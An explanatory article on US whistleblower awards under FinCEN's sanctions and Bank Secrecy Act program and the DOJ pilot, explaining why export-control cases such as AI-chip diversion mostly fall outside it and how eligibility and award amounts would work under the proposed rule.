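# US whistleblower awards for reporting sanctions and export-control violations

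## The agencies, the laws and how paying for tips works

The United States government runs two programs that pay people for tips about companies and individuals who move money or goods illegally. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury Department bureau that enforces anti-money-laundering laws, runs the first. Congress created that program in January 2021 and extended it to economic sanctions violations in December 2022. The Justice Department's Criminal Division runs the second, the Corporate Whistleblower Awards Pilot Program (the DOJ pilot), which it opened on August 1, 2024, for three years. Foreign nationals can earn awards from both.

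A whistleblower whose tip leads to a successful case under the FinCEN program is due a share of the penalties the government collects, which can reach tens of millions of dollars in a big case. FinCEN has not yet paid anyone under the program. It will not start until it has a final rule on procedures, and as of December 2026 it has only proposed one.

### Sanctions, export controls and the agencies behind them

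Sanctions are restrictions on dealing with particular countries, companies or people. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), another part of Treasury, administers them. On October 1, 2026, OFAC sanctioned the A7 Network, a shadow banking operation with ties to Russia that Iran used to evade earlier sanctions, according to a Treasury announcement republished by Newsroom America. Once OFAC lists a person or organization, Americans generally may not do business with them and must freeze any of their property that they hold. The type of business makes little difference, so a bank can break the law by passing along a sanctioned company's payment for office furniture as well as one for drone parts.

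Export controls require a license to send certain items or technology to certain places, users or uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, decides who gets one. Suppose a trading company buys servers containing advanced AI chips, declares that they will stay in Malaysia, and then ships them to a data center in China without the required license. The shipment is a violation because of where the chips ended up, even if nobody involved is on a sanctions list and every payment passes through respectable banks. Enforcement officials call this diversion, which means sending controlled goods to a buyer or country other than the one on the paperwork.

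A single deal can break both sets of rules, as when a company sells controlled electronics to a sanctioned Iranian firm. The distinction still matters to a would-be whistleblower, because different agencies enforce different laws and the FinCEN program covers only some of those laws.

| Agency | Laws | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| FinCEN (Treasury) | Bank Secrecy Act, which makes banks and other businesses keep records, run anti-money-laundering programs and report suspicious activity | Imposes civil penalties; runs the Treasury whistleblower program |
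| OFAC (Treasury) | International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most sanctions; Trading With the Enemy Act of 1917; Foreign Narcotics Kingpin Designation Act, aimed at drug traffickers | Administers sanctions; brings civil cases against violators |
| BIS (Commerce) | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the basis of today's controls on commercial goods such as AI chips | Grants and refuses export licenses; brings civil cases against violators |
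| Justice Department | Criminal provisions of all these laws | Prosecutes; runs the DOJ pilot |

FinCEN can pay an award only if Treasury or the Justice Department has brought a case under the Bank Secrecy Act or one of the three sanctions laws. The statute that sets out the program, 31 U.S.C. § 5323, does not list ECRA, so a tipster gets nothing from FinCEN for a case that BIS brings by itself, however large the fine. The statute uses "monetary sanctions" to mean fines and other money that a wrongdoer has to pay, not sanctions in OFAC's sense.

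The agencies' work overlaps. On the day OFAC sanctioned the A7 Network, FinCEN proposed to bar transfers of funds tied to the network's sub-agents and issued an alert to help banks spot suspicious activity. A bank that fails to report such activity may violate the Bank Secrecy Act even if it never knowingly served a sanctioned customer. *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a $125 million penalty that FinCEN imposed on UBS Financial Services in August 2026 for willful violations of the act, FinCEN's largest ever against a broker-dealer under that law.

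IEEPA covers much more than sanctions. Once the president has declared a national emergency, it allows the government to regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Treasury uses it to restrict American investment in certain sensitive technologies abroad, and the Justice Department uses it to keep Americans' bulk personal data from countries of concern. FinCEN expects tips to help enforce both sets of restrictions, according to its proposed award rule, *Whistleblower Incentives and Protections* (2026).

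FinCEN shares the tips it receives with the Treasury and Justice Department offices that enforce the listed laws, according to its *Whistleblower Program* page. The page names OFAC and three Justice Department sections, including the Counterintelligence and Export Control Section, but not BIS.

### The bargain

The people best placed to notice an illegal shipment or a disguised payment usually work for the company responsible, or for its bank, freight agent or customer. They often have good reason to keep quiet. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that employment practices can make staff less willing to report possible crimes to federal authorities. It also found that paying for information that leads to recovered funds can help encourage disclosure.

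Under an award program, a private person gives the government information it does not already have. Officials investigate and, if the evidence supports it, bring a case. If the case ends in a penalty and the wrongdoer pays it, the tipster receives a share. The tipster is never a party to the case. Under the False Claims Act, a much older law against defrauding the government, a private person can file the lawsuit in the government's name, but neither the FinCEN program nor the DOJ pilot allows that.

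Awards cost the government little because the money comes from what wrongdoers pay. The tipster bears most of the risk. Under the FinCEN program, a tipster is paid only if the penalties in the case exceed $1 million, the information led to the result, and the government collects the money. Officials may pass over a good tip because they lack staff, or settle the case for less than the threshold. FinCEN notes in its proposal that neither Treasury nor the Justice Department has to tell the tipster how a case is progressing.

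The wait alone may discourage people from reporting. The Justice Department (2026) addressed that problem in October by announcing a separate program for tips about fraud, including health-care and government-benefits fraud. It noted that most government programs pay only after a criminal case is completely finished, including forfeiture and appeals. The new program pays $10,000 to $30,000 when a tip leads to charges, and the tipster can still seek a larger award later.

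### From informants' rewards to a standing fund

Treasury could pay for tips about money laundering long before 2021. Such rewards date from 1984, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *New Law Enhances Reward Program for AML and Sanctions Whistleblowers* (2023), but the rewards were small. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rewards for informants* section lets Treasury pay for original information that leads to a recovery of more than $50,000, and caps the payment at 25 percent of the recovery or $150,000, whichever is less.

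Once a recovery reaches $600,000, the dollar cap applies and the maximum award stops growing. A quarter of a penalty like the one against UBS would be $31.25 million, but the informant could receive at most $150,000, and Treasury could lawfully pay nothing. The regulation implemented an older version of section 5323, which had the same limits and was still in the U.S. Code (2011). Congress has since rewritten the statute, but the regulation remains in place until FinCEN's new rule replaces it.

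The model for a more generous program came from the securities markets. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the financial crisis, set up an award program at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. A person who voluntarily gives the SEC original information that leads to a successful case, with penalties above $1 million, has a right to payment. The securities provisions of the U.S. Code set the minimum award at 10 percent of what the government collects, and the maximum is 30 percent. The money comes from a dedicated fund that, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Program Rules* of 2020, replenishes itself and does not depend on annual appropriations by Congress.

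The Anti-Money Laundering Act, which became law on January 1, 2021 as part of the annual defense bill, borrowed much of this design for Treasury but left out both guarantees. It capped awards at 30 percent of the penalties collected but set no minimum, and Treasury could pay them only from money Congress had appropriated in advance. The awards covered only violations of the Bank Secrecy Act.

The SEC's statute rewards information that a person gives to the SEC, but Section 5323 also rewards people who report to their employer, even as part of their job, so banks' compliance officers can qualify. Under the proposed rule, they would also have to send the information to FinCEN. The act also barred most employers from retaliating against whistleblowers and limited when officials could reveal a whistleblower's identity.

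The missing guarantees soon became a problem. Bloomberg Law's *FinCEN's Whistleblower Program Sharpens Focus on Money Launderers* pointed out that a Treasury secretary could have awarded as little as one dollar, which was likely to deter anyone with a career to lose. Whistleblower Network News' *The Time Is Now for Congress to Fix the AML Whistleblower Program*, from an outlet that campaigns for whistleblowers, described all awards under the 2021 law as discretionary. That is a slight overstatement, since the text already said Treasury "shall pay" an award. But the law gave whistleblowers little assurance, because it didn't specify an amount and Congress hadn't supplied the money.

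The lack of money was the more serious fault because it stopped all payments. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills will cost, reported in November 2022 that Congress had appropriated nothing for awards and that neither FinCEN nor the Justice Department had made any.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave Congress a further reason to act. The United States imposed sweeping sanctions, but people who reported a company for evading them could not claim an award unless the scheme also broke the Bank Secrecy Act. Sarah Poppy Alexander, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, said in *Experts Welcome Amendment to U.S. Whistleblower Bill* (2022), published by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, that tracking down sanctions violators had become "an urgent priority". Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who sponsored the amendment with the Democrats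 Raphael Warnock and Elizabeth Warren, also linked it to Russia in Whistleblower Network News' *AML Reform Is Urgently Needed, Says Senator Grassley*. The Senate took up the bill on December 7, 2022, and adopted Grassley's substitute text without objection (Congressional Record, 2022).

President Biden signed the Anti-Money Laundering Whistleblower Improvement Act on December 29, 2022, as part of a large spending bill, and it took effect immediately. It extended the award program, which already covered the Bank Secrecy Act, to the three sanctions laws and to conspiracies to violate any of the four. It also set the minimum award at 10 percent and kept the maximum at 30 percent.

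It also created the Financial Integrity Fund, which solves the appropriations problem in much the same way as the SEC's fund. Penalties from cases under the listed laws go into the fund until its balance passes $300 million. If the fund cannot cover an award, Treasury makes up the difference from the penalty in that case. The fund can pay only for awards, so FinCEN has to use other parts of its budget to pay the staff who read the tips.

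### The wait for a rule

The 2022 amendments provided money for awards but did not set procedures for paying them. Section 5323 directs Treasury to pay awards under regulations it writes itself, and Congress set no deadline for those regulations. Treasury had published none by February 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FinCEN Launches New Whistleblower Webpage* (2026).

FinCEN still received at least 270 tips between 2021 and May 2024, according to *FinCEN's Proposed Whistleblower Program*, an article on the legal commentary site Mondaq. That is fewer than two a week. The total covers time both before and after the 2022 amendments, so it cannot show whether the promise of a minimum award brought in more tips.

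The Justice Department moved faster, opening the DOJ pilot on its own initiative in August 2024. The pilot pays for tips about corporate crime out of forfeited property, which is property tied to a crime that the government has legally taken. In May 2025, the department widened the range of subjects that tips can cover.

FinCEN moved faster in 2026. On February 13 it opened a webpage for confidential tips, according to the law firm Orrick's *FinCEN launches website for whistleblower tips on fraud and BSA/AML violations* (2026). That month, Grassley and the Democrat John Fetterman sent a letter urging Treasury to finish the rule and start paying awards, which Fetterman's office published as *Fetterman, Grassley Urge Implementation of Whistleblower Program to Fight Money Laundering*. FinCEN announced a proposed rule on March 30 and published it on April 1 in the Federal Register, the government's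 daily journal of rules and notices. This was more than five years after Congress created the program, according to Covington's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Implement Its Whistleblower Program* (2026). The public had until June 1 to comment.

As of December 2026, the rule is not final. On November 23, FinCEN's *Program Updates* page still listed the April proposal as the program's only rulemaking. FinCEN has said it will start processing and paying awards once the rule is final, so it has paid none.

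The statute is already in force, including the 10 percent minimum, the fund and the ban on retaliation, and FinCEN could not remove those provisions by rule. The proposal covers how whistleblowers file tips and claim awards, how FinCEN would decide claims, and how it would interpret terms that Congress left vague. The proposal would also exclude some people whom the statute does not expressly exclude.

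A whistleblower would gain little by waiting for the final version. Under the proposal, anyone who has already sent information to FinCEN would not have to send it again. Someone who has told only OFAC, the Justice Department or an employer would still have to file with FinCEN within a reasonable time, which FinCEN intends to define in later guidance.

FinCEN is still publicly asking for tips. On September 10, 2026, it issued a bulletin requesting information about Iran-related illicit finance, and in late October it released translations in Arabic, Farsi, Hindi, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. FinCEN meant the bulletin for people inside and outside the United States, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Issues Seven Foreign-Language Translations of Iran Whistleblower Bulletin* (2026).

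## Which violations can earn an award

Whether a tip can earn a FinCEN award depends on which law the wrongdoer broke and which agency brought the case. FinCEN's proposed rule uses the terms "covered statute," "covered action" and "related action" to identify the cases that qualify.

### The four covered statutes

Under the proposed rule, the "covered statutes" are the laws that section 5323 lists: the Bank Secrecy Act, IEEPA, the Trading With the Enemy Act and the Foreign Narcotics Kingpin Designation Act. FinCEN would pay for information about a Bank Secrecy Act violation only if Treasury or the Justice Department first received it after January 1, 2021. For the other three laws, and for conspiracies, the date is December 29, 2022, and in all cases the violation itself can be older than the information.

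FinCEN's proposed tip form lists typical violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, such as a bank never filing reports of suspicious activity or a money transmitter operating without registration. Casinos, insurers, stockbrokers and dealers in precious metals can also break the act, and so can a private person, for instance by splitting up a cash payment so that the bank will not report it.

The crime that produced the money is usually not a violation of a covered statute. In a bulletin asking the public for tips related to fraud, FinCEN (2026) gave the example of a bank that does too little checking on a new company that has enrolled in a government benefit program and suddenly receives large federal payments. The bank's failure to check its customer violates a covered statute, but the benefit fraud the company may be committing does not.

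Even money laundering may not qualify for an award. The main money-laundering crimes are in title 18 of the U.S. Code, the federal criminal code, and the proposed rule defines the Bank Secrecy Act to include only one subchapter of title 31. FinCEN's form lists money laundering by a financial institution as an example of a Bank Secrecy Act violation, but the government would have to bring at least one claim under the act or one of the sanctions laws to produce an award.

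The Justice Department's Data Security Program, which is based on IEEPA, limits deals that would give access to Americans' bulk personal data or government-related data to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela or people tied to them. The data can include genetic, biometric, medical, financial and location records. If a US data broker sold the location histories of 100,000 phones to a Chinese company, the Justice Department could bring a case under IEEPA, and an employee who reported the sale could claim an award.

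### Covered actions and related actions

A covered action is a single court or administrative case that Treasury or the Justice Department brings under a covered statute, or for a conspiracy to violate one. The case must end successfully, with penalties above $1 million. Section 5323 specifies the agencies, the laws and the threshold, and the proposed rule adds details about what counts.

FinCEN would count fines, settlement payments, surrendered profits and interest, but not forfeited property, payments to victims or assets that OFAC has frozen. Excluding forfeited property matters in smuggling cases, where the government often seizes the goods. If a court ordered a smuggler to forfeit $50 million in equipment and pay a $500,000 fine, the case would fall short of the threshold even if prosecutors had charged it under IEEPA. FinCEN would also exclude any penalty that the whistleblower personally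 has to pay.

If a case includes at least one charge under a covered statute, the penalties for every charge in the case count toward the threshold. In FinCEN's example, a prosecution includes one count under the Bank Secrecy Act and one count of bank fraud, which is not a covered offense, and FinCEN would add the penalties for both. By the same reasoning, an ECRA fine would count if prosecutors charged the export violation and a sanctions violation in the same case.

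FinCEN could also combine separate Treasury and Justice Department cases that arise from substantially the same facts and end at about the same time. If FinCEN, OFAC and the Justice Department each imposed a $500,000 penalty after one tip, FinCEN could treat the three as a single covered action worth $1.5 million. Each of the combined cases must include a claim under a covered statute, so FinCEN could not add a BIS penalty under ECRA to a small OFAC penalty to reach the award threshold.

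FinCEN would not treat Internal Revenue Service (IRS) cases as covered actions, even though the IRS is part of Treasury. It would also exclude Justice Department prosecutions over undeclared foreign bank accounts when the IRS referred the case. The IRS has its own award program, which may pay for tips in these cases.

A related action is a successful case by a federal or state authority that is based on the same original information as a covered action. The definition does not require a covered statute, a minimum penalty or the same defendant. But a related action can earn an award only if the tip also led to a covered action. Morrison Foerster reported that Swedbank agreed in July 2026 to pay New York's financial regulator $50 million for withholding information. A tip that led only to a state penalty like that one would earn nothing from FinCEN.

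BIS can impose penalties for breaking federal law, so it fits the proposed rule's description of an authority that can bring related actions. If a tip led OFAC to fine an exporter $2 million and BIS to fine it $40 million, an eligible whistleblower would be due at least 10 percent of the $42 million, or $4.2 million, once the exporter paid. If OFAC settled for $900,000 instead, there would be no covered action, and the whistleblower would get no share of either penalty.

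FinCEN would also need evidence that BIS had acted on the tip. FinCEN expects most agencies to supply that evidence. If an agency cannot, the whistleblower would have to prove that the agency acted on the tip, which could be hard without having seen the investigators' files.

### How export controls ended up outside the program

ECRA and IEEPA are both in title 50 of the U.S. Code, but ECRA is in a chapter that section 5323 does not list. BIS's actions also don't qualify, because BIS is part of neither Treasury nor the Justice Department. If Congress only added ECRA to the list, the program would cover prosecutions for illegal exports, but a BIS penalty by itself would still not qualify for an award.

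Export controls once rested on IEEPA. When the Export Administration Act of 1979 expired in 2001, President George W. Bush kept the export regulations in force by declaring a national emergency under IEEPA. For the next 17 years, prosecutors generally charged illegal exports of commercial goods as IEEPA violations. In August 2018, Congress gave the controls their own permanent legal basis by passing ECRA as part of the annual defense bill.

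Congress passed the whistleblower amendment more than four years later, in December 2022. If it had passed the same wording in 2017, the amendment would have covered people who reported illegal chip exports that the Justice Department went on to prosecute. By 2022, the reference to IEEPA no longer covered most such cases. The amendment does not indicate whether Congress left export controls out on purpose.

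In April 2023, four months after the amendment, Seagate, an American maker of computer storage, agreed to pay $300 million for selling more than seven million hard drives to the Chinese technology company Huawei without the required BIS licenses. It was the largest penalty BIS had imposed on its own up to that time. If a Seagate employee had reported the sales and the program had covered them, the award would have been between $30 million and $90 million. Under the actual law, the employee would have received nothing, because BIS brought the case alone and under ECRA.

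A criminal prosecution does not necessarily make an export-control violation eligible for an award. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced charges in Florida against four people whom it accused of sending Nvidia AI chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The charges were for violating ECRA, smuggling and money laundering. The Justice Department is one of the agencies whose actions can lead to an award, but none of those charges comes under a covered statute. Fines in the case could lead to a FinCEN award only if prosecutors added a charge under a covered statute or the same tip led to a separate covered action.

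The gap in award coverage is widest for civil cases, which are easier to bring than criminal ones. Prosecutors have to show that an exporter broke the rules willfully, but BIS can impose a civil penalty without showing this, so it can act in a much wider range of circumstances (*FinCEN and the U.S. Department of Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security*, a 2023 joint notice to banks). The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum per violation ($353,534 in 2023), whichever is greater. An illegal sale of $100 million in AI servers could therefore bring a $200 million penalty, but the whistleblower would get no FinCEN award if BIS acted alone.

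BIS has no comparable award program. Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, noted that the agency collects penalties every year but offers whistleblowers no substantial incentives. A Senate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would create such incentives. The DOJ pilot has a separate list of offenses, so DOJ judges claims under it by different rules.

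### Four cases involving chips

The table applies the definitions to four possible violations. It assumes that the whistleblower is eligible and that the wrongdoer pays.

| Violation | Can FinCEN pay an award? | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier sells AI chips to a buyer under OFAC sanctions | Yes | Treasury or the Justice Department must win more than $1 million under a sanctions law, usually IEEPA |
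| A supplier ships AI chips without a license to a Chinese data center that is not under sanctions | No | Neither a BIS penalty nor a prosecution under ECRA is a covered action |
| A US bank ignores suspicious payments for that shipment, and BIS fines the exporter on the same tip | Yes, on both penalties | Treasury or the Justice Department must win more than $1 million from the bank under the Bank Secrecy Act; the BIS fine is then a related action |
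| A US investor funds a Chinese chip developer in breach of the outbound investment rules | Yes, under the current rules | Treasury or the Justice Department must win more than $1 million under IEEPA |

Whether a sale to a "sanctioned" buyer violates sanctions depends on which list the buyer is on and what that list restricts. The US government keeps several blacklists, and news reports often call a foreign company on any of them "sanctioned." OFAC's main one is the Specially Designated Nationals list. BIS keeps its own, including the Entity List of buyers to whom selling certain goods requires a license. Huawei was on the Entity List when Seagate sold it hard drives. OFAC restricted trading in Huawei's securities but did not forbid selling it goods, so Seagate's sales violated export controls, not sanctions.

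Whether a violation can earn an award can depend on who owns the company involved. OFAC's restrictions also apply to any company in which listed people or companies together own 50 percent or more, even if it is not listed itself. A tip that a Chinese data center has bought chips without a license would earn no award. If the whistleblower could also show that a company on OFAC's main list owns most of the data center, the same sale would also violate sanctions, and Treasury could bring a covered action.

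The destination can have a similar effect. OFAC enforces a general embargo on Iran under IEEPA, but the United States has no such embargo on China. An American company that shipped AI servers to an Iranian university without authorization would generally violate the embargo even if the university was not on OFAC's list. Sanctions and export controls overlap far more for Iran than for China. FinCEN's Iran bulletin is part of what the agency calls Operation Economic Outcast, according to Newsroom America.

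If the data center has no sanctioned owner and the goods went to China, the shipment itself cannot qualify a whistleblower for an award. The government also decides which charges to bring. Under the proposed rule, a whistleblower could ask a court to review FinCEN's refusal of an award, but could not appeal a decision by Treasury or the Justice Department about whom to investigate or prosecute. Two people could report similar shipments and only one qualify for an award, because prosecutors brought a sanctions charge in one case and charged only ECRA violations in the other.

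The bank may be the best way in. US banks have to report a transaction if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that someone is using the bank to evade export controls. FinCEN and BIS told banks in 2023 to look closely at payments for certain technologies, and they put AI chips and the graphics processors used in supercomputers on that list. Among the warning signs they described were:

- a customer who refuses to say who will use the goods
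- a buyer who pays far more than the market price
- a payment that was due from a country of concern and at the last minute comes through a different country or company
- a trading company or mail center that appears in the paperwork as the final recipient

Suppose a compliance officer at a US bank flags several such payments for AI servers, and managers tell the officer to let them through without a report. The officer's tip leads FinCEN to fine the bank $5 million and gives BIS the evidence to fine the exporter $40 million. The FinCEN case is a covered action because the bank broke the Bank Secrecy Act. The BIS case is based on the same information, so it becomes a related action, and the award would be between $4.5 million and $13.5 million. Someone at the exporter who reported only the shipment would get no award from the $40 million fine.

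A bank does not break the law just because a smuggler used it. FinCEN and BIS warned that no single warning sign necessarily points to a crime, and a bank that looked into a well-disguised payment and reasonably found nothing wrong may have met its obligations. The reporting duty falls on financial institutions that the Bank Secrecy Act covers, so a Malaysian bank with no US operations generally has no duty to report to FinCEN, and smugglers may prefer to use one. But US firms have faced large penalties. The record penalty against UBS Financial Services was FinCEN's second against the firm, which had paid $14.5 million in the earlier case, according to Morrison Foerster.

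BIS may have no case against an American who invests in a Chinese chip developer, because the investor ships nothing. But Treasury's outbound investment rules, in effect since January 2, 2025, prohibit some American investments in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and require investors to notify Treasury of others. The award program covers both the law behind these rules, IEEPA, and the agency that administers them, Treasury, through its Office of Investment Security.

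Violations of the outbound investment rules may not remain eligible for awards. In December 2025 Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which gives the investment restrictions their own statute and requires Treasury to write new regulations. The IEEPA rules stay in effect until it does. FinCEN mentions the new act in a footnote to its proposal but does not explain there whether violations of the future regulations would count. If Treasury based them on the new act alone, outbound investment could drop out of the award program, much as export controls had already moved beyond its reach by 2022. Treasury could reduce that risk by also relying on IEEPA, and Congress could remove it by adding the new act to the list in section 5323.

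### What officials have told the public about export-control tips

BIS has encouraged people who know about illegal exports to consider the FinCEN program. Matthew Axelrod, then the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, issued a memorandum about disclosing violations on April 18, 2023. He used it to draw attention to the newly expanded awards, according to *Expansive New Bank Secrecy Act, Sanctions Whistleblower Program*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

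The memorandum dealt mainly with companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *New U.S. Department of Commerce Policy Further Incentivizes Disclosures* (2023), BIS would treat a company's decision not to disclose a significant violation as a reason for a heavier penalty. It would also give credit to a company that had reported another exporter, if the company later faced enforcement itself. So BIS does reward some tips, but with leniency rather than money, which has some value for a chip distributor that reports a competitor but very little for a warehouse manager who has broken no rules.

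A law firm's commentary on the memorandum, JD Supra's *BIS to Industry*, told readers that they might receive money if their tip also involved sanctions violations. That is the main route to an award, but a Bank Secrecy Act violation can also qualify. A tip about sanctions earns an award only if Treasury or the Justice Department brings a case and wins more than $1 million.

Later statements made the distinction easy to miss. On July 26, 2023, the Commerce, Treasury and Justice Departments issued a joint note on how companies should disclose violations of sanctions, export controls and other national security laws. The note also stressed the new whistleblower provisions, according to *U.S. Authorities Release Joint Guidance on Voluntary Self-Disclosure* by NASCUS, an association of state credit-union regulators. Because the note discussed sanctions, export controls and whistleblower awards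 together, a reader could easily have assumed that the awards covered both kinds of violation.

The program covers sanctions violations by anyone subject to US law, including manufacturers and shipping companies. It does not cover export-control violations themselves, but a bank that fails to report suspected export evasion can violate the Bank Secrecy Act, which the program does cover. American Banker's *Treasury eyes bank whistleblowers as it steps up sanctions enforcement* was therefore close to the truth about banks, but too narrow about sanctions, when it reported that Treasury would reward tips about possible violations of "U.S. sanctions and export controls at financial institutions".

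In their joint notice of November 2023, FinCEN and BIS asked banks to label reports of suspected export evasion with a special code, and suggested that banks might also send tips to BIS through its web form, email address or hotline. They did not mention awards. The omission was not misleading, because the notice was for financial institutions and only individuals can earn awards. But the agencies also did not explain to bank employees that they could earn an award for reporting their own bank's failure to report.

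FinCEN's more recent descriptions are more precise. When it opened its tip page in February 2026, FinCEN asked for information on fraud, money laundering and sanctions violations, and did not mention export controls. The page names the four covered statutes. The proposed tip form has boxes for sanctions, the Bank Secrecy Act, the Data Security Program and outbound investment. A person with evidence of an unlicensed chip shipment would have to describe it in a blank space for tips that fit none of these categories.

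The proposed rule would still let FinCEN pass such a tip to other agencies, including BIS, according to Mondaq. BIS might then investigate and collect a large penalty, but the whistleblower would get no share of it unless the tip also led to a covered action.

People who go to BIS first face another risk, because section 5323 rewards only information given to Treasury, the Justice Department or an employer. Under the proposed rule, a whistleblower who started with OFAC or an employer could keep the date of that first report when filing with FinCEN later, but one who started with BIS could not. The rule also requires a tip to be voluntary, meaning that the whistleblower sends it before any agency asks about the matter. If BIS investigators questioned the whistleblower before the FinCEN filing, that filing might no longer qualify. Anyone who reports a chip shipment to BIS and suspects that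 a sanctioned buyer or a negligent US bank was involved would do better to file with FinCEN at the same time.

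## What a tip must achieve and how FinCEN would calculate the award

Under the proposed rule, a whistleblower who reports a violation of a covered statute can receive an award only if the information is new to the government, is given voluntarily, and leads to a successful case. The whistleblower must then notice that the case has ended and apply in time. FinCEN expects few people to apply. It received about 87 original tips a year from 2021 through 2024, and only about 3 percent of tipsters later applied for an award. Within three years of a final rule, it expects up to 250 new tips and about 15 applications a year.

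### Filing the tip

Suppose a clerk at an American machine-tool exporter notices that a trading company in Dubai is paying for equipment that ends up at a Russian factory on OFAC's main sanctions list. The clerk would report this on FinCEN's online form, which has up to 95 questions, 23 to 44 of them required. The clerk would not need a lawyer and could file anonymously. FinCEN would give the tip a reference number and use it to connect any later evidence and the eventual award claim to the tip. About 61 percent of past tips were followed by at least one supplement.

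The tip must contain "original information," which means that it has to meet four conditions:

- It comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis.
- Treasury and the Justice Department do not already have it from someone else.
- It does not come entirely from public sources, unless the whistleblower was the source behind them.
- The government first received it after the program's start date for that type of violation.

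"Independent knowledge" means facts that the whistleblower did not get only from public sources. The facts can be second-hand. If the clerk never saw the shipping papers but heard about the Russian factory from a warehouse colleague, FinCEN would still treat that as independent knowledge.

"Independent analysis" means an evaluation that produces important insights the public does not generally have, even if the underlying material is public. A researcher might match customs records against company registries and show that three apparently unrelated buyers belong to the same sanctioned owner. That looks like independent analysis, but the tip could still fail the third condition. The statute excludes information taken entirely from hearings, government reports or the news media, and FinCEN would add "any other publicly available source" to stop people from submitting material copied from the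 internet. Read literally, the addition could also exclude original analysis that uses only public records. FinCEN probably does not intend this, since its definition of analysis expressly allows public material, but the final rule would be clearer if it said so.

A whistleblower often cannot tell whether the government already has the information. FinCEN would consider what the investigating team knew or could reasonably have found in the normal course of its work. If another part of OFAC had already collected evidence of the Russian shipments and the investigators had access to it, the clerk's report of the same facts would not be original.

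The clerk must also submit the tip before receiving a request about the matter from Congress, a government agency or a self-regulatory organization (an industry body that polices its members, such as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority for stockbrokers). An informal phone call from an investigator would count as a request, just as a subpoena would. A request to the clerk's employer could also make a later tip involuntary "in some circumstances," which FinCEN plans to explain in guidance. Those circumstances matter because investigators often start by sending the company a subpoena, which a clerk may never hear about.

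### Whether the tip led to the case

FinCEN would apply one of two tests, depending on whether any federal or state agency was already investigating the conduct.

If none was, the tip must be specific, credible and timely enough to make an agency open or reopen an investigation, or look into different conduct as part of an existing one. The agency must then win a case based at least partly on the conduct in the tip. The clerk would meet both requirements if the tip prompted OFAC to investigate the exporter and fine it for the Russian shipments. But suppose OFAC decided those shipments were lawful, found illegal sales to Cuba in the same files, and fined the exporter only for those sales. The clerk would probably get nothing, even though OFAC would never have opened the files without the tip.

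If an agency was already investigating the same conduct, the tip must have "significantly contributed" to the successful result, which FinCEN describes as a higher standard. FinCEN gives the example of a person investigators had not questioned who comes forward with evidence they lacked and needed to prove the case. It does not explain how much less would be enough.

The whistleblower will usually not know which test applies. An investigation by BIS or a state regulator could trigger the higher standard, even if OFAC did not know about the exporter. FinCEN would consult the agencies involved and make the final decision.

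A whistleblower who reports to an employer first can still get credit for the information. If the clerk tells a manager and the exporter then confesses to OFAC, FinCEN would treat the information as the clerk's, as long as the clerk also files with FinCEN within a reasonable time.

### The 120-day wait

Some people would have to wait at least 120 days after learning something before they could send it to FinCEN and remain eligible for an award. The wait would apply to:

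- officers, directors, trustees and partners who learned the information because of their position
- employees whose main job is audit or compliance, and people at outside firms that do this work
- anyone who learned the information through the organization's own process for finding and dealing with violations

The last group could include junior staff. The clerk who noticed the Dubai payments while processing invoices could file at once, but a colleague who first heard about them from the company's internal investigators would have to wait.

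Suppose the exporter's compliance officer learns about the shipments on March 1. The officer could file with FinCEN on June 29 at the earliest. In the meantime another employee might report the same facts, or OFAC might call the officer with questions. The officer's best protection would be to report the problem inside the company immediately, because FinCEN would treat the date of that report as the date of the tip.

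Read literally, the wording leaves another way around the delay. The waiting period applies to providing information "to FinCEN," and a whistleblower who goes first to OFAC or the Justice Department keeps the date of that report. The compliance officer could therefore tell OFAC on March 2, file with FinCEN at the end of June, and keep the March 2 date. FinCEN does not discuss this possibility, which would defeat much of the purpose of the wait, so a careful lawyer would not rely on it before the final rule appears. FinCEN also does not say whether someone who files too early could fix the mistake by filing again.

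### Claiming the award

After a successful case, the whistleblower would have to apply for an award. FinCEN would post a notice of each covered action on a Treasury website, and the whistleblower would have 90 days from that date to apply. For a related action, the deadline would be 180 days after the notice or after the related action succeeds, whichever is later.

The government would not have to tell the clerk about the notice. An investigation can take years, and by the time it ends the clerk may have changed jobs and stopped checking the website. Justice Department cases could be harder to follow, because FinCEN would post them only when the department supplies the information. FinCEN would also decide whether a case is a covered action that deserves a notice.

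Anyone who applied for an award before the rule takes effect would have to submit a new application.

FinCEN would first send the whistleblower a preliminary decision and allow at least 30 days for a response. After the final decision, the whistleblower would have 30 days to appeal to a federal court of appeals. The United States Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* allows appeals over whether someone gets an award, but not over the amount if the award follows the statute's rules. The clerk therefore could not ask a court to raise a 10 percent award to 30 percent, but would have a much better case against an 8 percent award if FinCEN had no legal basis for going below the minimum.

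The court would see only part of the file, because FinCEN would leave out its internal deliberations, classified and law-enforcement-sensitive material, reports that banks file under the Bank Secrecy Act, and documents that only another agency holds. This could make it hard to challenge a finding that a tip did not contribute to a case, because the best evidence may be in files that OFAC never shared with FinCEN.

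FinCEN would pay after the government has collected the penalty and everyone who claimed an award from the same notice has finished appealing. A rejected claimant with a weak case could therefore delay payment to someone whose claim nobody disputes by appealing. The proposal gives whistleblowers deadlines at each stage but sets none for FinCEN's decisions.

### The formula

The total award must be between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties the government actually collects in the covered action and any related actions. If C is the amount collected and A is the award:

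0.10 × C ≤ A ≤ 0.30 × C

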